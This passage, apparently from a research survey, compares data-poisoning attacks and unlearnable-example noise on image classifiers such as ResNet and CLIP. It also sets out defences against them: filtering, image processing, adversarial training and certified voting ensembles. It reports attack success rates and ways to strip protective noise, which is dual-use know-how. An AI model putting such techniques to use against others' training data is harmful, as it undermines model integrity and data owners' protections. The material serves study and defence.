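Many victim models are fine-tuned from pretrained weights instead of trained from random ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this undoes much of the protection that unlearnable examples give. They trained ResNet-18 victims on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet.

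| Noise | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Synthetic, with no surrogate | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Liu and colleagues' game-theoretic generator | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The pretrained network reached 84.10% accuracy on clean images, so Transferable Unlearnable Examples lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. The game-theoretic generator was the best of the older methods here, but a pretrained ResNet-50 still reached 71.42% against it.

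A network with random weights can lower its training loss fastest by learning the noise. A pretrained network already has features that distinguish animals from vehicles, so learning the pictures is just as easy as learning the noise. Li and colleagues supported this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. The more they replaced, the worse the victim did on clean images. They also found that when a network was trained from scratch, its weights moved much less with error-minimising noise than on clean images, while a pretrained network's weights moved about as much in both cases.

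Most of these methods had made their noise on untrained networks, so the choice of surrogate might have been the problem. To check, Li and colleagues remade the noise with ImageNet-pretrained surrogates. The victim's accuracy with error-minimising noise fell only slightly, from 61.82% to 59.84%. With robust error-minimising noise it fell more, from 74.46% to 56.08%, but the protection was still poor. Matching the surrogate to the victim isn't enough if the noise is optimised only for a low training loss, because a pretrained network can reach a low loss by using the image content instead of the noise.

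The size of the effect depends on how the victim fine-tunes. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, which probably helps a network keep its pretrained features. Their pretrained ResNet-50 reached 57.54% on data with error-minimising noise, while the pretrained ResNet-50 in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review reached 30.76%.

The choice of pretraining data also matters, but not consistently. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, a victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58% accuracy, and one pretrained on photographs of house numbers reached 28.33%. This is expected, since a network learns little about animals from house numbers. When CIFAR-100 was the perturbed dataset, however, pretraining on house numbers gave the higher accuracy, 62.57% compared with 33.67% for pretraining on CIFAR-10.

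**A proposed remedy.** Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, makes the noise override the picture. Each class has its own noise pattern. Write *x*ᵢ for an image of class *i* and δᵢ for that class's pattern. The owner solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x_i + \delta_j),\, j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, i\big), \quad j \neq i$$

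The inner problem is ordinary training on the published images, in which dog images carry the dog pattern and the label "dog". In the outer problem, the owner puts the cat pattern on a dog image and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the image as "cat". BAIT thus uses the earlier test with exchanged noise as an objective.

To approximate the solution, the owner copies a pretrained surrogate, trains the copy for one look-ahead step and updates a noise generator. They then train the surrogate itself on the new noise. The wrong labels get harder in three stages, from the class that the network most easily confuses with the correct one, to random classes, and finally to the least likely class. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained victim's accuracy was 23.68% with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy with the full method was 20.77%, still far above the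 1% expected from guessing.

BAIT's noise also worked on victims whose pretraining differed from the surrogate's. A victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet reached 20.58% accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10. But ImageNet pretraining is modest by current standards, and larger models may be much harder to disrupt. Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, by fine-tuning its last image layers on CIFAR-10. It reached 90.52% with clean images and 90.19% with error-minimising noise. Their own noise had reduced every network trained from scratch to near-chance accuracy, but it lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 86.24%. CLIP scored 79.21% before any fine-tuning, so training on the perturbed images still improved it by about 7 points. Cai and colleagues did not test BAIT on CLIP.

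Pretraining can make targeted attacks more effective. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network, but in only 3% against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. A frozen feature extractor helps the attacker because its features don't change while the victim trains. The same stable features make unlearnable images less effective, because they let the victim recognise the pictures despite the noise.

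### What seems to govern transfer

The clearest evidence for using varied surrogates comes from the benchmark's fine-tuning test. Schwarzschild and colleagues made 250 feature-collision poisons against either one network or an ensemble of several architectures. Using the ensemble lowered the success rate on the known network from 93% to 79%, but raised it from 17% to 69% on networks unknown to the attacker. For convex polytope, the rate on unknown networks rose from 5% to 37%, with almost no loss on the known one. The gain would be less impressive if the ensembles included the victims' own architectures, but we would expect this pattern if poisons made on a single network exploit its peculiarities.

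This may also explain why MetaPoison's poisons lost so little of their success when they moved from ResNet20 to other architectures, while gradient matching with one surrogate lost about half its success on MobileNetV2. MetaPoison's 24 surrogates all have the same architecture, though, so varying the starting weights and stages of training may be enough for transfer. The comparison is loose because MetaPoison's test allowed recolouring and used victims trained without augmentation. *Witches' Brew* reports that ensembles gave only a modest improvement for the extra computation they required.

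Variety can't help if the surrogate and victim respond to different features. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisons made on a linear classifier had no effect on a convolutional network. Autoregressive noise also hardly affects fully connected networks. But deep convolutional networks seem to learn features similar enough that noise made on one disrupts the others almost as much. Transformers fall somewhere in between, at least when trained from scratch.

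The fraction of the data that the attacker changes matters even more. If every image carries a pattern that predicts its label, almost any network trained from scratch will learn the pattern, whatever its architecture. Changing the architecture often reduces the owner's protection by only a few points, whereas adding a modest number of clean images, as described earlier, removes nearly all of it.

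Poisoning more images also helps targeted attacks on unfamiliar networks. With an ensemble, feature collision succeeded in 19.5% of trials with 50 poisons and 69% with 250. The fine-tuning dataset has 250 images per class, so using 250 poisons meant altering every image in one class. To see how realistic that is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. No source supplied more than 14 results for any class, and the largest source for frogs supplied five.

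## Defences and how far they hold

Poisons work only if the victim trains on them in roughly the form the attacker made and roughly the way the attacker expected. The victim can remove the poisons, alter the images, change the training, or combine many networks so that a few poisons can't change the answer. A fair test of any of these defences needs an attacker who knows about it and plans for it. With unlearnable examples, the "victim" is whoever collects the pictures without permission, and this collector has the advantage of choosing a defence after the poisons are fixed.

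### Removing poisons before training

A simple outlier filter removes images whose features look unusual for their class. It does little against gradient matching, because the poisons' features are distributed much like those of clean images. *Witches' Brew* tested such a filter with 4% of the training set poisoned, which put 2,000 poisons in a class of 5,000 images. Of the 500 images the filter removed, 248 were poisons, whereas removing 500 at random from that class would have caught about 200.

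Deep k-NN removes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature collision, which places images labelled "dog" among images of fish in that space. The filter should work less well against MetaPoison, whose poisons can make a network misclassify the target without lying near it.

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, compares each training image with a few that an expert has already verified. By default there are 22: two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two confirmed poisons. The features come from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, so the poisons have no influence on them. The estimated probability that an image is a poison is

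$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of verified image *j*, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant τ, learned in advance, controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image with similarity 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all the clean images gets 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.6, it would get 0.27 and stay.

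The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 over 20 trials, with 500 poisons and a bound of 8. The brackets give the average number of poisons among all the images removed. EPIC, the last method, drops images whose training gradients are isolated from those of other images.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15% | 0% (490 of 995) | 0% (34 of 221) | 0% (388 of 9,192) |
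| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% (500 of 847) | 20% (65 of 252) | 10% (448 of 9,242) |
| Gradient matching | 75% | At most 5% (482 of 844) | 10% (19 of 205) | 10% (58 of 19,405) |

SAGE also kept success at or below 5% with bounds of 16 and 22. Zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

The gradient-matching results for the other two filters are hard to believe. Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. EPIC removed 39% of all the images but only 12% of the poisons, so deleting the same number of images at random would have caught more. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7% with Deep k-NN, although it removed only 0.4% of the training set. The defended networks were probably trained under different conditions from the undefended ones, which may explain part of the fall in attack success.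 The same doubt applies to SAGE's apparent loss of about five points of accuracy in this test. SAGE's success against the attack is more credible, since it removed 96% of the poisons. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, SAGE lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 2 points.

SAGE's main requirement is the two confirmed poisons. At a 1% budget, an inspector who made no mistakes would have to check about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of poisons, as the professional annotators did, would have to check about 1,400. SAGE also needs clean examples, and when Han and colleagues picked these at random rather than taking two from each class, it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

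Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about SAGE. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably make each one weaker. SAGE assumes that unknown poisons resemble the known ones, so dissimilar poisons could defeat it even if the attacker didn't know which images the expert had checked. SAGE also did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 bullseye-polytope poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but the sample was small, with six successes falling to two.

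### Washing out the perturbation

Random crops and flips do little against gradient matching if the attacker simulates them while making the poisons. Owners of unlearnable examples can do the same, but they have to guess what the collector will do.

A low-pass filter removes fine detail from an image and keeps the large shapes. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns that vary slowly or quickly from pixel to pixel, deletes the fast ones and reassembles the rest. Cai and colleagues applied this filter to several kinds of unlearnable examples before training ResNet-18 networks on them. One kind came from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which calculates a guaranteed upper limit on how accurate certain networks can be after training on the data. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

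| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| Synthetic | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
| Game-theoretic generator | 13.25% | 41.97% | 8.35% | 37.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10.62% | 23.60% | 2.62% | 56.23% |
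| Cai and colleagues | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that earlier methods' protection collapses under low-pass filtering. Their figures support this for some methods but not for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, which kept most of its effect. That noise may have been the per-class kind, since both unfiltered figures match those Huang, Ma and colleagues published for it. The filter also lowers accuracy on clean images, by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

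Despite Wang and colleagues' guarantee, filtering restored accuracy on CIFAR-100 to within 7 points of the clean result. The guarantee covers only networks whose weights are close to those of the owner's surrogate, and a collector can easily train a network whose weights are further away.

JPEG compression also removes fine detail, and Cai and colleagues combined it with the low-pass filter. At the lowest quality they tried, 10 out of 100, a network trained on images with error-minimising noise reached 81.93% accuracy, compared with 82.24% for one trained on clean images processed the same way. The processing removed nearly all of the noise's effect, though it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. At quality 90, the network trained on the noisy images reached only 25.48%. With Cai and colleagues' own noise, which they designed to survive filtering, accuracy was 10.98% at quality 90 and 54.56%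 at quality 10.

D-VAE, a neural network that reconstructs each image without the perturbation, removed the older kinds of noise most effectively. It raised accuracy to 91.42% for error-minimising noise and 91.77% for autoregressive noise, and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than 1.5 points. Another method finds the directions in pixel space that a linear classifier uses to predict the labels and removes them from every image. This worked well on synthetic noise (87.99%) but failed on autoregressive noise (13.03%), as expected for a pattern that isn't linear.

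Cai and colleagues' noise remained effective against both methods, with accuracies of 12.23% and 10.50%. But both methods predate this noise. A collector who knew about it could design a defence against it, which would be a harder test.

### Changing how the network trains

A network under adversarial training can't rely on faint patterns, because the perturbation added to each image can cancel them. Fu and colleagues measured how large the perturbation has to be by training ResNet-18 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8 on every image.

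| Bound in adversarial training | Clean images | Error-minimising | Fowl and colleagues' targeted noise | Neural tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% |
| 1 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% |
| 3 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% |
| 4 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% |

A bound of 1 was enough to defeat the targeted noise. Error-minimising noise needed a bound of 3 or 4, which lowered accuracy on clean data by about 4 or 5 points. On CIFAR-100, however, a bound of 1 raised accuracy with error-minimising noise from 1.60% to 71.47%, compared with 71.90% for clean images.

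Robust error-minimising noise is designed to withstand adversarial training, but a data collector can still get around it by using a different network or adding clean images. With an adversarial training bound of 4, the noise held ResNet-18 to 48.16% accuracy but had almost no effect on DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% when trained on the protected images and 83.27% when trained on clean ones. The protection also failed when 20% of the images were clean. A ResNet-18 trained on the clean images alone reached 79.41%, and adding the protected images raised this to 88.09%, so the network did learn from them.

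Adversarial training doesn't defeat every shortcut. In Cai and colleagues' tests, noise that changes one pixel per image held accuracy to 11.08% under adversarial training, probably because the change to that pixel is too large for a small perturbation to cancel. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised accuracy to 76.40% with the same noise but gave only 26.19% with error-minimising noise. A collector who doesn't know which noise an owner used can therefore try several methods and check each network on a few clean images.

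**Learning from a few clean images.** A collector who has some clean images can also train a network on the protected images and then fine-tune it on the clean ones. Wang and colleagues did this with 5–10% of CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80%, while changing the weights only slightly. But Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% by training on a clean 10% alone, so this result doesn't show that the network learned anything useful from the protected images.

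Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for perturbed inputs, but not for poisons aimed at another image. To adapt it to poisoning, the victim would simulate the attack at each training step by treating some images in the minibatch as targets, perturbing others to act as poisons against them, and training the network to classify the targets correctly anyway. This takes more computation than ordinary training, and the victim has to guess how the attacker makes the poisons.

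Differentially private training limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that no single image has much influence on the weights. *Witches' Brew* found that this could weaken gradient matching, but the noise needed to reduce the attack's success below 15% on CIFAR-10 also lowered validation accuracy by more than 20%.

The formal guarantee of differential privacy is also weak against hundreds of poisons. If changing one image can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.1, changing 500 images could multiply it by up to 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The protection that *Witches' Brew* measured is therefore only an experimental result. The paper reports no attempt to adapt the poisons to private training, and an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often.

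### Guarantees from voting

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The main approach trains many networks on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Goldblum and colleagues explain that this approach relies on the poisons being few compared with the whole dataset.

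Suppose the victim divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images among 50 networks by a fixed rule that the attacker can't influence, so each network trains on 1,000 images. For one test image, 30 networks vote "bird", 14 vote "dog" and six vote for other classes. Each poison goes to only one network, so it can change at most one vote. If eight poisons each turn a vote for "bird" into a vote for "dog", the two classes tie at 22. If ties go to the class that comes first in the list, the answer is still "bird". A ninth poison could change it, so the certificate for this image is eight poisons.

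The certified number of poisons is half the winner's lead in votes, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving. The attack may need many more poisons in practice, because the proof assumes that a single poison can always control a network's vote.

Eight poisons is far fewer than the 500 in a typical attack with a 1% budget. Even a unanimous vote of 50 networks would certify a prediction against only 25 poisons. To certify one against 500, the victim would need at least 1,000 networks, each trained on about 50 images, or five per class. Such networks would be poor classifiers and would rarely agree.

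Researchers have found better ways to divide the data and count the votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the networks on overlapping sets of images, which raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 test images by up to 3.87% without lowering clean accuracy. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, hold a second vote between the two leading classes, using each network's scores for them. This improved certified accuracy by up to 3–4% over the earlier voting methods, and by about 12–27% when combined with a boosted version of the original method.

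Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one poison always controls a vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, they calculate how many changed labels it would take to change each network's vote. If every vote in the example took three changed labels, the attacker would need 27 to change the answer instead of nine. On CIFAR-10, this let ten networks withstand up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 networks with the older calculation. But the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, and the guarantee covers only changed labels, not clean-label poisons.

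The October 2026 method of Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, does cover them. Each network trains on a random sample of the images with random noise added to the pixels. Sampling leaves out most of the poisons, and the noise partly hides the perturbations on the rest. If each sample contains *k* images and a fraction *q* of the dataset is poisoned, one version of their bound on how far an attacker can shift the share of votes for any class is

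$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} \binom{k}{s} q^s (1-q)^{k-s} \left[\, 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \right]$$

Here *s* is the number of poisons in the sample, *r* is the greatest Euclidean length of a perturbation, σ is the size of the added noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction in front of the brackets is the probability of drawing *s* poisons, and the term in brackets is an upper bound on their effect.

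With samples of 100 images, a 1% budget and σ = 0.35, the noise level in one of Rose and Oprea's CIFAR-10 tests, the bound is about 0.38 if perturbations have a length of at most 0.5. The attacker could lower the winner's share by that much and raise a rival's by the same amount, so this bound certifies a prediction only if the winner leads by more than 77 percentage points. The usual limit of 8 per pixel allows a length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which raises the bound to about 0.63, the probability that a sample contains any poison at all. At that size, the added noise gives almost no extra protection, and no lead is large enough to certify a prediction.

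Rose and Oprea saw the same pattern on MNIST, where limiting the perturbation's length to 1 helped considerably but limiting it to 2 hardly helped. Their best results came from easier tasks, such as telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, where they certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, even when the attacker could also alter the test image. They trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment.

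### Protecting the most vulnerable images first

If a defence takes too much work to apply to every prediction, the defender could use it where an attack is most likely to succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes ranking test images by EPA, its measure of how reliably clean networks classify them, and starting with those that score lowest. The defender could inspect these images by hand, check whether several networks agree on them, or use a certified defence.

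The defender doesn't need to know the attack or, in most cases, the correct labels, because the networks' most common answer can replace them. That answer was correct for 98.18% of the 40% of CIFAR-10 test images on which the networks were most consistent. The reliability ranking can separate the easiest and hardest targets well. With VGG-13 networks, gradient matching succeeded in every attempt on the least reliable images but in only 9% or 22% of attempts on the most reliable ones, depending on the chosen label.

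The proposal is a guideline, and the main experiments don't test whether following it stops attacks. The defender needs the important images in advance, which is possible for a fixed list of faces but not for new photographs. The ranking was also unreliable on TinyImageNet. An attacker who knew about the guideline could choose a target that the defender had left unprotected, since gradient matching sometimes succeeds even on the most reliably classified images.
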